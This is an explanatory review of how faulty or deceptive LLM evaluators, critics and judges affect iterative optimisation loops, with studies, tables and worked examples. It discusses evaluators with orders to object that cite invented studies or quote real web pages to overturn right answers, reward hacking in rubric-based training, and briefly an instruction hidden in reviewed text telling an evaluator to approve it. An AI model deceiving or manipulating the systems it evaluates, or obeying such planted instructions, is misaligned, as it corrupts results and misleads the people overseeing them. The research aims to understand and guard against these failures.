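# How wrong or misleading LLM evaluators affect the iterative optimisation of AI systems

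## What is an LLM evaluator, and how does a feedback loop use its criticism?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to a prompt, which is whatever text it receives. An LLM evaluator is an LLM that scores or criticises an output, usually one written by another model. The model that produced the output is the generator, and the evaluator's written comments are the critique. In a feedback loop, the system receives the critique and changes something in response. The generator then produces a new output, the evaluator reviews it, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator finds no more faults or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

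Different papers call an LLM evaluator a "judge", "critic", "grader" or "verifier". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checks that come with guarantees, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Under that definition, an LLM evaluator is not a verifier because it comes with no guarantee.

Loops use LLMs as evaluators mostly because code is too rigid for many tasks and human experts are too slow. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the trade-off. Ordinary code that compares an answer with the expected one is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail a good answer that takes an unexpected form. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. A loop of ten rounds over a thousand tasks needs ten thousand evaluations, which an LLM can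 finish overnight but a team of experts can't. An LLM can also evaluate open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and someone has to calibrate them against human ones.

Often there is no automatic test for the quality being judged. No test suite can decide whether a web page looks generic, for example. In March 2026 Anthropic described a loop for designing web pages in which one instance of its model Claude writes the page and another opens it in a browser, clicks around, scores it on criteria such as originality and writes a critique. The loop runs for 5 to 15 rounds. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that LLM evaluators are also appealing for code when tests are missing or incomplete.

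### One round, step by step

Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *AIME*, a paper on using several evaluators at once, write a round in a notation that fits most of these systems:

1. The generator receives a prompt *x* and produces an output *y*.
2. The evaluator reads *x* and *y* and produces an evaluation *e*: a score, a critique or both.
3. An LLM turns *e* into advice *f* on what to change.
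4. An LLM uses *f* to write the next *x* or the next *y*.

Some systems merge the second and third steps, and one model can play every part. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout.

Ideally the evaluation would be *e* = *l*(*y\**, *y*), where *y\** is the right answer and *l* measures how far the output *y* falls short of it. For many tasks nobody has *y\**. A reference-free evaluator works without it, and Patel and colleagues describe its verdict as *l*(*ŷ*, *y*), where *ŷ* is the evaluator's implicit approximation of the right answer. Mistakes in *ŷ* then become mistakes in *e*, which explains why an evaluator tends to struggle with the same problems as the generator. This account may be too pessimistic for tasks where checking is easier than solving. For example, one can see that a program will crash without knowing how to write a better one.

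TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) is a prominent software library that implements the round. It borrows the term "gradient" from neural network training, where a gradient is a list of numbers used to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its error shrinks. A textual gradient is written advice for improving a text, such as "this function fails on negative inputs, so check the sign first". TextGrad gets this advice by showing an LLM the output and the criticisms of it, then asking how to improve whatever produced that output. When a system chains several LLM calls, TextGrad passes advice backwards from call to call, imitating the chain rule of calculus.

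A final LLM call makes the change. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a simplified version of its instruction, which ends, "Incorporate the criticisms, and produce a new variable." That version includes no step for checking whether the criticisms are right.

A numerical gradient is calculated from the error, whereas a textual gradient is another LLM output, so *f* can be bad even when *e* is correct. The analogy tends to hide this difference. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* and concluded that it does not accurately explain how these methods behave.

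### Two ways to be wrong

An invented example shows what a bad critique does. The task is to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or `None` (Python's value for "nothing") if the list is empty. The generator writes:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The evaluator's critique is "Correct and concise. No changes needed," so the loop stops. The first time someone passes an empty list, the function divides by zero and crashes. This is a wrong acceptance, because the evaluator accepted a faulty output. Papers that count acceptance as the "positive" verdict call it a false positive.

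Now suppose that the generator had got it right:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This time the critique is "`not numbers` is also true for a list of zeros, so `[0, 0]` wrongly returns `None`. Test for `None` explicitly." It sounds like the remark of a careful reviewer and it is false, since Python treats only an empty list this way. The generator complies:

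```python
def average(numbers):
    if numbers is None:
        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The list of zeros still gives 0, but the empty list crashes again. The evaluator has made a wrong rejection (called a false negative in the same papers), and the revision has broken working code.

A wrong acceptance normally ends the loop with the fault still in place, whereas a wrong rejection keeps the loop going and can lead the generator to change something that worked. Repetition makes both mistakes worse. Suppose the generator never fixes a certain fault and the evaluator misses it one time in ten, independently in each round. A loop that stops at the first approval and allows up to ten rounds will then release the faulty output with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

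An early example of an evaluator accepting wrong answers comes from *Self-Refine* (2023), in which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, up to four times. On school mathematics, the critique from ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least 19% of all the answers even though they were wrong, which is about three quarters of the wrong ones. The loop raised the score from 74.8% to 75.0%.

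An evaluator can also make one kind of mistake far more often than the other, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had candidate evaluators mark answers to medical questions criterion by criterion, and compared the marks with the majority vote of three stronger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, wrongly accepted 37.1% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 1.0%, disagreeing with the majority on 38.1% in total.

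### Random error, systematic error and deception

Whether an error does lasting harm depends a lot on whether it repeats. If the evaluator complains about the list of zeros in one run out of ten, the error is random, and asking several times and taking the majority view will usually remove it. If it makes the same complaint whenever `not numbers` appears, the error is systematic, meaning it recurs on the same kind of output, and the majority view will contain it too.

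LLM evaluators' sensitivity to the order of answers is well documented. An evaluator that prefers whichever of two answers comes first will prefer the same answer every time the comparison is rerun in that order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed 32.0% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% of those from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Some of those changes may be noise, but the rest would bias every round if the designer always presented the new version second.

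Deliberate deception needs separate treatment because its errors are placed on purpose. Someone may hide an instruction in the text under review telling the evaluator to approve it, or an evaluator may write critiques intended to mislead. Such an evaluator could judge ninety-nine pieces of code correctly and misjudge the one with the security hole, so its measured accuracy of 99% would reflect very little of the danger.

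### What the loop changes

Some loops, such as Self-Refine and TextGrad's "instance optimisation" mode, change a single answer. A bad critique then damages only that answer, for example by leaving one `average` function that crashes on empty lists. Chen and colleagues write that refined outputs "evaporate" when the episode ends.

Other loops change a prompt that the generator will use repeatedly. In one experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticise the work of the weaker GPT-3.5 and rewrite its instructions, and GPT-3.5's accuracy at counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. Reusing the prompt also makes mistakes more harmful. If the false complaint about zeros led to the instruction "never use `not` to test for an empty list", that instruction would affect every function the generator wrote from then on, and later rounds would build on it. For this reason, *PID-Gated Continual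 Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) describes the prompt as a persistent state "whose bad edits compound". Newer systems also rewrite the tools and code around the model, which raises the same problem.

The third kind of loop changes the model's weights, and here the critique usually has to become a number. In the set-up of Mahmoud and colleagues each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and the evaluator marks each criterion as met or not. When all the criteria describe desirable properties, the reward is

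reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria marked as met) / (sum of all the weights).

Suppose three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets only the first two gets 8 of 10 points, a reward of 0.8. If the evaluator wrongly credits the third as well, the reward rises to 1.0. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to write like those with higher rewards, so it reinforces whatever earned the undeserved credit.

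Leading developers use LLM evaluators in training. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, rules and test cases work for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek uses an LLM evaluator with rubrics. The same network serves as generator and evaluator, and is trained in both roles together. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, because the generator and evaluator are the same network, they also share gaps in knowledge.

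### Keeping every revision, or only those that pass

Self-Refine returns its last revision, even if an earlier one was better. Melcer and colleagues call the equivalent approach in prompt optimisation "naive" selection, where each new prompt immediately replaces the old one. In "validated" selection, the optimiser first tests the new prompt on a validation set, a group of tasks reserved for this purpose, and keeps the prompt only if the score improves.

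Validation is common when the loop edits prompts, and TextGrad's prompt experiments used it. GEPA, a more recent optimiser, tests each proposal on a small batch of tasks and, if the score rises, on the full validation set (*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, 2026). *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for doing worse on cases that the original prompt handled correctly. It accepts a new prompt only if the gain on difficult cases is greater than the loss on a sample of 20 of those cases, after the loss is multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor starts at 1.5 and grows with every step.

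The protection this gives depends on who does the scoring. A one-line test that `average([])` returns `None` would have rejected the bad revision above, however persuasive the critique. If the evaluator that wrote the critique also scores the validation set, its error about zeros will probably count in favour of the broken version. Stricter gates can also discard useful versions, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface*, a study of loops that rewrite prompts, tools and code. A loop that revises one answer to a new question often has no validation set. Anthropic's engineer, reviewing the web pages by eye, regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

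### Two questions about robustness

"Robust to bad feedback" can mean that the evaluation stays accurate under difficult conditions, such as a swapped answer order or a misleading answer. Researchers can test this without a loop by comparing *e* with a trusted verdict. The phrase can also mean that the loop's final result stays good even when some evaluations are wrong. Testing this requires a held-out check of true quality that is hidden from both the evaluator and the optimiser.

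Unreliable feedback can still improve a system, and an evaluator with access to the right answers can still give advice that makes it worse. Xu ran a small guessing task in which simulated feedback was wrong 10% of the time. TextGrad still reached 88.0% accuracy, against 47.8% for a prompt that never changed. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the evaluator had access to the right answers, and the prompt under revision scored 74.1%. Advice drawn from a question the model had got wrong raised the score to 88.9%, while advice drawn from a question it had already got right lowered the score to 38.5%.

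## How often is an LLM's criticism wrong, and how much does its quality matter?

LLM evaluators make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current Anthropic models as code reviewers: Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5. Each reviewed the same 90 patches (proposed changes to a program), which AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's official tests, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking every case, the researchers judged 55 wrong and 35 correct.

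The models ran at low, medium and high "effort", a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

High effort helped every model, but even the best setting caught only 30 of the 55 wrong patches. The sample is hard because the official tests had already removed the patches with obvious faults. The labels may also be too strict. A later run of Opus 5.5 reviewed the wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the problem report did not require what the failing test checks, so the models may have been right to accept some of them.

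Opus also reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true change rate could still be as high as 16%, but the result suggests that most of these errors are systematic.

Wrong rejections can make up a large share of all rejections even when the evaluator rejects few of the correct patches, because most patches are correct. Among Django patches that pass the official tests, about one in six fails the stricter tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong ones and 48 of the 833 correct ones. About a third of its rejections would be mistaken, and in a feedback loop each of those would prompt the generator to change working code.

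*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) reports a larger test, which measures only missed bugs. It uses 1,000 past code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private industrial code, where reviewers more often need knowledge from outside the changed lines to recognise a bug. Some LLM reviewers also relied on misleading descriptions and comments that came with the code.

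In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 searched five entire projects and reported 1,707 problems. It found 21.2% of the 755 bugs that maintainers had fixed, and only 10.0% of its reports matched one of them. The other 90% are not necessarily false, since maintainers don't find or fix every bug.

Evaluators of mathematics also make both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, lists an LLM with a wrong-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a wrong-rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Evaluators often lean towards acceptance, but AceMath-7B-RM, a small scoring model in the same synthesis, had a wrong-acceptance rate of 2.0% and rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

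An evaluator may also fail to notice that the task itself is faulty. In one algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), the statement to be proved is false. Some models wrote proofs that relied on invented algebraic facts. Human graders gave these proofs 0 out of 1, while nearly every leading LLM evaluator gave them 0.9. On another problem with a false premise, evaluators took marks off the solutions that pointed out the error.

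Larger models are only modestly better evaluators in some settings. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than leading models at checking competition proofs, and up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

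### Longer critiques catch more bugs and invent more

An evaluator can find more faults by complaining more, but more of its complaints may be false. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

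For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code themselves, taking about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. However, the models' critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' did.

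To vary the length of the critiques, the researchers generated 28 candidates for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

score = *r* + λ*h*

Here *r* is a second model's estimate of how highly a contractor would rate the critique, *h* is the number of passages it criticises, and λ is an adjustable weight on *h*. Suppose a short critique has *r* = 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a long one has *r* = 1.4 and criticises five. With λ = 0.1, the short one scores higher, at 2.2 against 1.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 2.9 against 2.6. Raising λ produced critiques that covered more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model, because testing each setting would have taken a separate, expensive training effort.

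A single critique can contain both kinds of comment. In one published example, the task was to open a file only if it lay inside a folder called `/safedir`, and the code checked whether the file's path began with that string. CriticGPT identified a real security hole, since files in folders with similar names, such as `/safedir2`, would pass the check. It also criticised the code for opening files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing. A generator that followed both comments would close the hole and add write access that nobody requested.

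Imperfect critiques can still be useful when a person checks them. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer using its critique, and in 24% of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But reviewers found no such fault in the other 76% of cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, and an automatic loop would have acted on those critiques too.

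Newer models face the same trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with several models. With Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, it found 23–29% of the known issues, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. With Opus 4.8, it found 13% of the issues, and 16% of its comments matched one. The paper's own tool rechecks its comments and deletes those that the code change directly contradicts. It found 12–20% of the issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one, so filtering seems to remove false complaints while losing fairly few correct ones.

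*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with the judgements of expert scientists. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, precision (the share of criticisms that held up) also rose, from 88.9% to 93.8%, while the share of the experts' own points that the model raised fell from 32.3% to 26.6%. Claude Opus models raised more of those points (38–39%), but their precision was 71–76%. *MMPCBench* (2026), which gives models flawed questions that include images, also reports that models that notice more flaws can raise more false alarms about valid questions.

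### What better feedback is worth

Error rates alone don't show how much harm a bad critique does. Some experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 measured this by giving the same generator feedback of differing quality. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had two open models, InternLM2-20B and Llama2-70B, revise answers to mathematics and coding problems. The figures are the percentages of revised answers that were correct.

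| Source of the feedback | Revisions by InternLM2-20B | Revisions by Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 7.15 | 5.33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.33 | 12.47 |
| Human annotators | 50.50 | 42.34 |

InternLM2-20B thus did almost five times as well with human feedback as with its own. But part of that gap comes from knowing the right answers, because GPT-4 had access to them when it drafted the feedback that human annotators then reviewed and revised.

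The benchmark also includes a condition with no feedback. Averaged over the models tested, 43.66% of the mathematics and coding revisions were correct with human feedback, 14.44% with no feedback and 13.01% with the model's own. Self-criticism did not improve results on these tasks, but it helped a little on tasks such as translation and summarising, where the average quality score was 5.48 with the model's own feedback and 5.16 without any.

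*CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's answers got worse when it revised them using its own critiques. On a broad set of Chinese-language tasks, its answers scored 6.385 before revision, 6.300 after it followed its own critiques and 6.545 after it followed GPT-4's. These differences are small, and GPT-4 was also the grader, so it may have favoured revisions based on its own advice. An evaluator that helps on average can still do harm in a subject where it reasons badly. On logical reasoning, GPT-4's critiques lowered the score from 5.318 to 4.455, a bigger drop than ChatGPT's own critiques caused.

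The usefulness of a critique is hard to judge by reading it. On a scale that sets the human feedback at 8, GPT-4 gave InternLM2-20B's feedback on the mathematics and coding problems 7.53, although it led to about a fifth as many correct revisions as the human feedback. Checking the verdict alone is also unreliable, because an evaluator may correctly call a solution wrong but blame a step that was fine and miss the real mistake. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people read critiques from an earlier benchmark that graded verdicts. In 26.0% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor.

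RealCritic instead grades a critique by the correction it leads to. A model reads a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and earns credit only if the final answer is right. A strong solver could earn credit by ignoring the given solution and starting again, so Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this.

Five of the six models tested did worse after criticising their own answers, losing between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points on average. Most corrected few of their wrong answers and made more of their right ones wrong. GPT-4o's score on a set of science and mathematics questions fell from 59.9% to 42.5%. The sixth model, o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, gained 3.3 points on average but also lost heavily on the science and mathematics questions.

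The models had more success with other models' solutions, where revision raised the share that were correct from about half to between 55.1% and 65.6%. Even so, four of the six models would have scored higher by solving the questions from scratch.

Repeating the critique usually didn't help. Three models declined steadily from round to round, and one stayed roughly level. GPT-4o improved at first on other models' solutions but declined on its own solutions. Only o1-mini kept strong gains throughout.

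### Criticism, or just another attempt?

A better answer after criticism doesn't prove the criticism helped, since the generator also had another try. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the two effects for GPT-4. It used problems for which a program can serve as a sound verifier, meaning it accepts every correct solution and no wrong one.

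In Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it is to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds. In the last two columns, GPT-4 was given the same prompt repeatedly, without feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

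| Task | One answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique worked worst where GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 95.8% of correct graph colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and usually ran out of rounds, ending on a later, worse one. GPT-4 also objected to connections that did not exist. In Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. It judged Blocksworld plans better, with 18.6% wrong acceptances and 15.5% wrong rejections, and self-critique raised the score on that task from 40% to 55%.

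With a sound verifier, scores improved on all four tasks, but on three of them the content of the feedback made little difference. Asking the model again from scratch brought gains comparable to those from detailed feedback, so the benefit came almost entirely from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. The exception was Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts. Listing every error raised it to 83%.

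Fresh attempts have limits as well. If each attempt at graph colouring had an independent 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or about 93%, of the problems. GPT-4 solved 40%, so it must have kept failing on some of the same graphs. Good advice should help most on those problems, but GPT-4 seems to have been unable to use it.

This seems to conflict with CRITICEVAL, where human feedback roughly tripled the share of correct revisions. The results may not be comparable, though, because Stechly and colleagues' program pointed out an error without suggesting a repair, while Lan and colleagues' annotators had the correct answers and aimed to give helpful suggestions. CRITICEVAL also didn't test letting the model try many times and having a verifier select an answer, so it can't show whether the human feedback would work better than that.

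Without the verifier, extra attempts achieved little. Stechly and colleagues took GPT-4's most common answer out of 15, which was correct for 6% of the Game of 24 problems, 14% of the graph colourings, 42% of the Blocksworld problems and 4% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. Single answers did almost as well. Where no sound verifier exists, an LLM evaluator has to choose which attempt to keep, and its errors affect that choice even when its advice is good.

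## How easily does a wrong critique overturn a right answer?

When an evaluator wrongly rejects a right answer, the loop loses that answer only if the generator then changes it to a wrong one. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, rejected 6% of the correct Django patches, so even a generator that broke every patch Opus rejected would lose only 6% of the correct ones in a round.

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models give up right answers when an evaluator always objects. The results varied widely between models. On one set of school science questions, GPT-4o gave up 36–45% of its right answers, while OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave up 3–7%.

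### Evaluators with orders to object

Ming and colleagues sorted evaluators by intent and knowledge. A constructive evaluator tries to correct mistakes, a hypercritical one faults every answer, and a malicious one attacks only right answers, so it has to know which ones are right. Hypercritical evaluators are a more realistic danger than malicious ones in an ordinary optimisation loop, because an evaluator can easily fault every answer without knowing which are right.

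The evaluators with no knowledge picked a stock complaint that gave no reasons. Others used an LLM's own knowledge to criticise the specific answer. Of these, the "strategic" evaluators wrote like scholars and cited invented studies and experts, while the "persuasive" ones were conversational and tried to raise doubts. The best-equipped evaluators searched the web and quoted real pages.

In most of the tests, the same model served as both generator and evaluator. The generator was instructed to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, so it was free to reject feedback it judged wrong.

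A single stock complaint lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. Critiques of the specific answer usually lowered accuracy more. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after one round with a hypercritical evaluator on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two things a sentence refers to.

| Generator | ARC: before | ARC: invented studies | ARC: conversational | WinoGrande: before | WinoGrande: invented studies | WinoGrande: conversational |
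|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 54.6 | 63.6 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 97.2 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 95.4 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 77.5 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, resisted wrong critiques far better than the other models. They were more vulnerable to conversational doubt than to invented studies, while GPT-4o was more vulnerable to invented studies. A stock complaint with no reasons lowered o4-mini's ARC-Challenge score by about five points, more than the invented studies did.

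A hypercritical evaluator objects to every answer, which prompts some useful corrections, so the fall in accuracy understates how many right answers change. A malicious evaluator leaves wrong answers alone, so the fall comes entirely from lost right answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 33.9% when a hypercritical evaluator cited invented studies, and to 18.4% when a malicious one did. The malicious evaluator therefore overturned about 58% of GPT-4o's right answers (1 − 18.4/44.1). Gemma's accuracy on the same questions rose from 32.6% to 36.7% under the conversational hypercritical evaluator, but the malicious version overturned roughly 39% of its right answers.

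Ming and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. For GPT-4o with the conversational hypercritical evaluator, the rate was 70.8% on ARC-Challenge and 77.6% on WinoGrande, but 32.7% on GPQA Diamond and 13.1% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. High recovery on easy questions doesn't help much because few of the initial answers are wrong.

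Recovery can also be an artefact of having few options. WinoGrande questions have only two, so switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. Combining accuracy and recovery shows that, when the evaluator cited invented studies, GPT-4o switched on about 64% of the WinoGrande questions it had got right and 66% of those it had got wrong, so whether its answer was right made almost no difference. By the same calculation, o4-mini switched on about 7% of its right answers and 44% of its wrong ones, so it distinguished good objections from bad ones to a useful degree.

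A stronger evaluator can do more harm to a weak generator. When GPT-4.1 invented the studies, Qwen2.5's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 60.4%, compared with 68.0% when Qwen2.5 invented them itself. On WinoGrande, the malicious version lowered Qwen's accuracy to 18.8%, compared with 34.8% when Qwen was its own evaluator. In the conversational style, the stronger evaluator made little difference. Designers often choose a strong model to criticise a weaker one because its critiques are more often right, but its wrong critiques may also be harder for the weaker model to reject.

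### Critiques that quote real web pages

Ming and colleagues built a benchmark called WAFER-QA to test critiques backed by real evidence. For each question, a GPT-4.1 agent searched the web for evidence supporting an answer other than the official one. The researchers repeated the search three times and kept the question only if every search found plausible evidence. That left 574 questions with a passage to read and 708 without one. Most questions failed this filter, with about 10% to 26% passing in the reading datasets.

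Accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the stronger models after one such critique, with o4-mini the main exception. Recovery was low for every model, at 7.5–20.6%. The accuracy of o3-mini fell sharply here, but it lost only 4.3 points to invented studies on ARC-Challenge. So real quotations seem to be much more persuasive than invented ones, at least for models that reason before answering.

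Some of these changed answers are defensible, though. One question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the official answer is plastic soda bottles. According to the critique, smelters make aluminium for drinks cans using coke that comes from crude oil, which is true and might make a thoughtful person hesitate. The benchmark probably contains unusually many such cases, because its filter keeps only questions for which the web supports a second answer.

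When Ming and colleagues told the models that they could give several answers or point out an ambiguity, the models did so in only 14–27% of cases under the hypercritical evaluator and usually picked one answer instead. Ambiguity is also a weaker explanation for the 574 questions with a passage. The passage is supposed to settle the answer, yet the models' accuracy on these questions still dropped steeply.

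### What happens when the loop keeps going

A single round doesn't show where a loop will end up, since later rounds may repair earlier damage or add to it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe repeated revision with a model that has two states, right and wrong. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round. Let *c* be the chance that a right answer stays right, and *w* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

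next accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

Accuracy stops changing when the next value equals the current one. Setting *a* = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w* and collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(1 − *c* + *w*) = *w*, so the loop settles at

*a\** = *w* / (1 − *c* + *w*)

The settling point *a\** does not depend on the starting accuracy. Accuracy will fall if it starts above *a\** and rise if it starts below. Each round multiplies the distance from *a\** by (*c* − *w*). If *c* is larger than *w*, accuracy approaches *a\** from one side. If *w* is larger, the multiplier is negative, so accuracy alternates between above and below *a\**, getting closer each round.

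GPT-4o's results on ARC-Challenge with the conversational hypercritical evaluator can serve as an example. Accuracy went from 96.5% to 63.6%, and *w* was 0.708. Substituting these values gives

0.636 = 0.965·*c* + 0.035 × 0.708

so *c* is about 0.63. The malicious evaluator provides a check, because it leaves wrong answers alone and its result should simply be *a*·*c*. Dividing 61.6% by 96.5% gives 0.64, which agrees well. The settling point is then 0.708 / (1 − 0.633 + 0.708), or about 66%. GPT-4o would lose nearly a third of its accuracy and never get it back, however long the loop ran.

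A highly accurate generator can lose much more accuracy than it can gain from another round. At 96.5% accuracy, it has about 28 right answers for every wrong one. Even if a round fixed every wrong answer, overall accuracy would fall if the generator also changed more than 3.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Ordinary evaluators approve many answers, which makes *c* higher than in these experiments. If *f* is the chance that the evaluator faults a right answer and *d* is the chance that the generator then changes it to a wrong one, *c* = 1 − *f*·*d*. If the evaluator faults 6% of right answers and the generator changes 37% of those to wrong ones, *c* is about 0.98. A round would then turn about 2% of right answers wrong, instead of the 37% when every right answer is faulted.

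The same equation fits loops with no hostile evaluator. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived it independently in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated *c* and *w* from one round and used them to predict the results of five rounds. They tested eight models, all from before 2025, on eight datasets, prompting each model to reconsider by asking the question again. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the loops still converged on the same final value. In these experiments *c* was larger than *w*, so accuracy levelled off smoothly.

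### Why some answers swing back and forth

Ming and colleagues also ran the hypercritical evaluator for four rounds. Accuracy fell, rose, fell and rose again sharply for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, while it stayed fairly steady for o4-mini. One of the most common sequences of answers to a single question was right, wrong, right, wrong, right.

The two-state model can produce that history for individual questions. But it treats each change as independent, so different questions soon change at different times and overall accuracy levels off. In the worked example above, the predicted accuracies are 96.5%, 63.6%, 66.1% and 65.9%, which barely zigzag.

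The recovery rates also show the mismatch. Of the GPQA Diamond questions that GPT-4o initially got wrong, it had 31.1% right after round one, 23.1% after round two, 29.9% after round three and 20.5% after round four. The first figure comes from the single-round experiment and the rest from the longer one. With *c* and *w* estimated from the first round, the two-state model predicts 31% after round one and 33% after every later round. Qwen2.5's rates varied more, at 25.0%, 15.0%, 29.2% and 14.2%.

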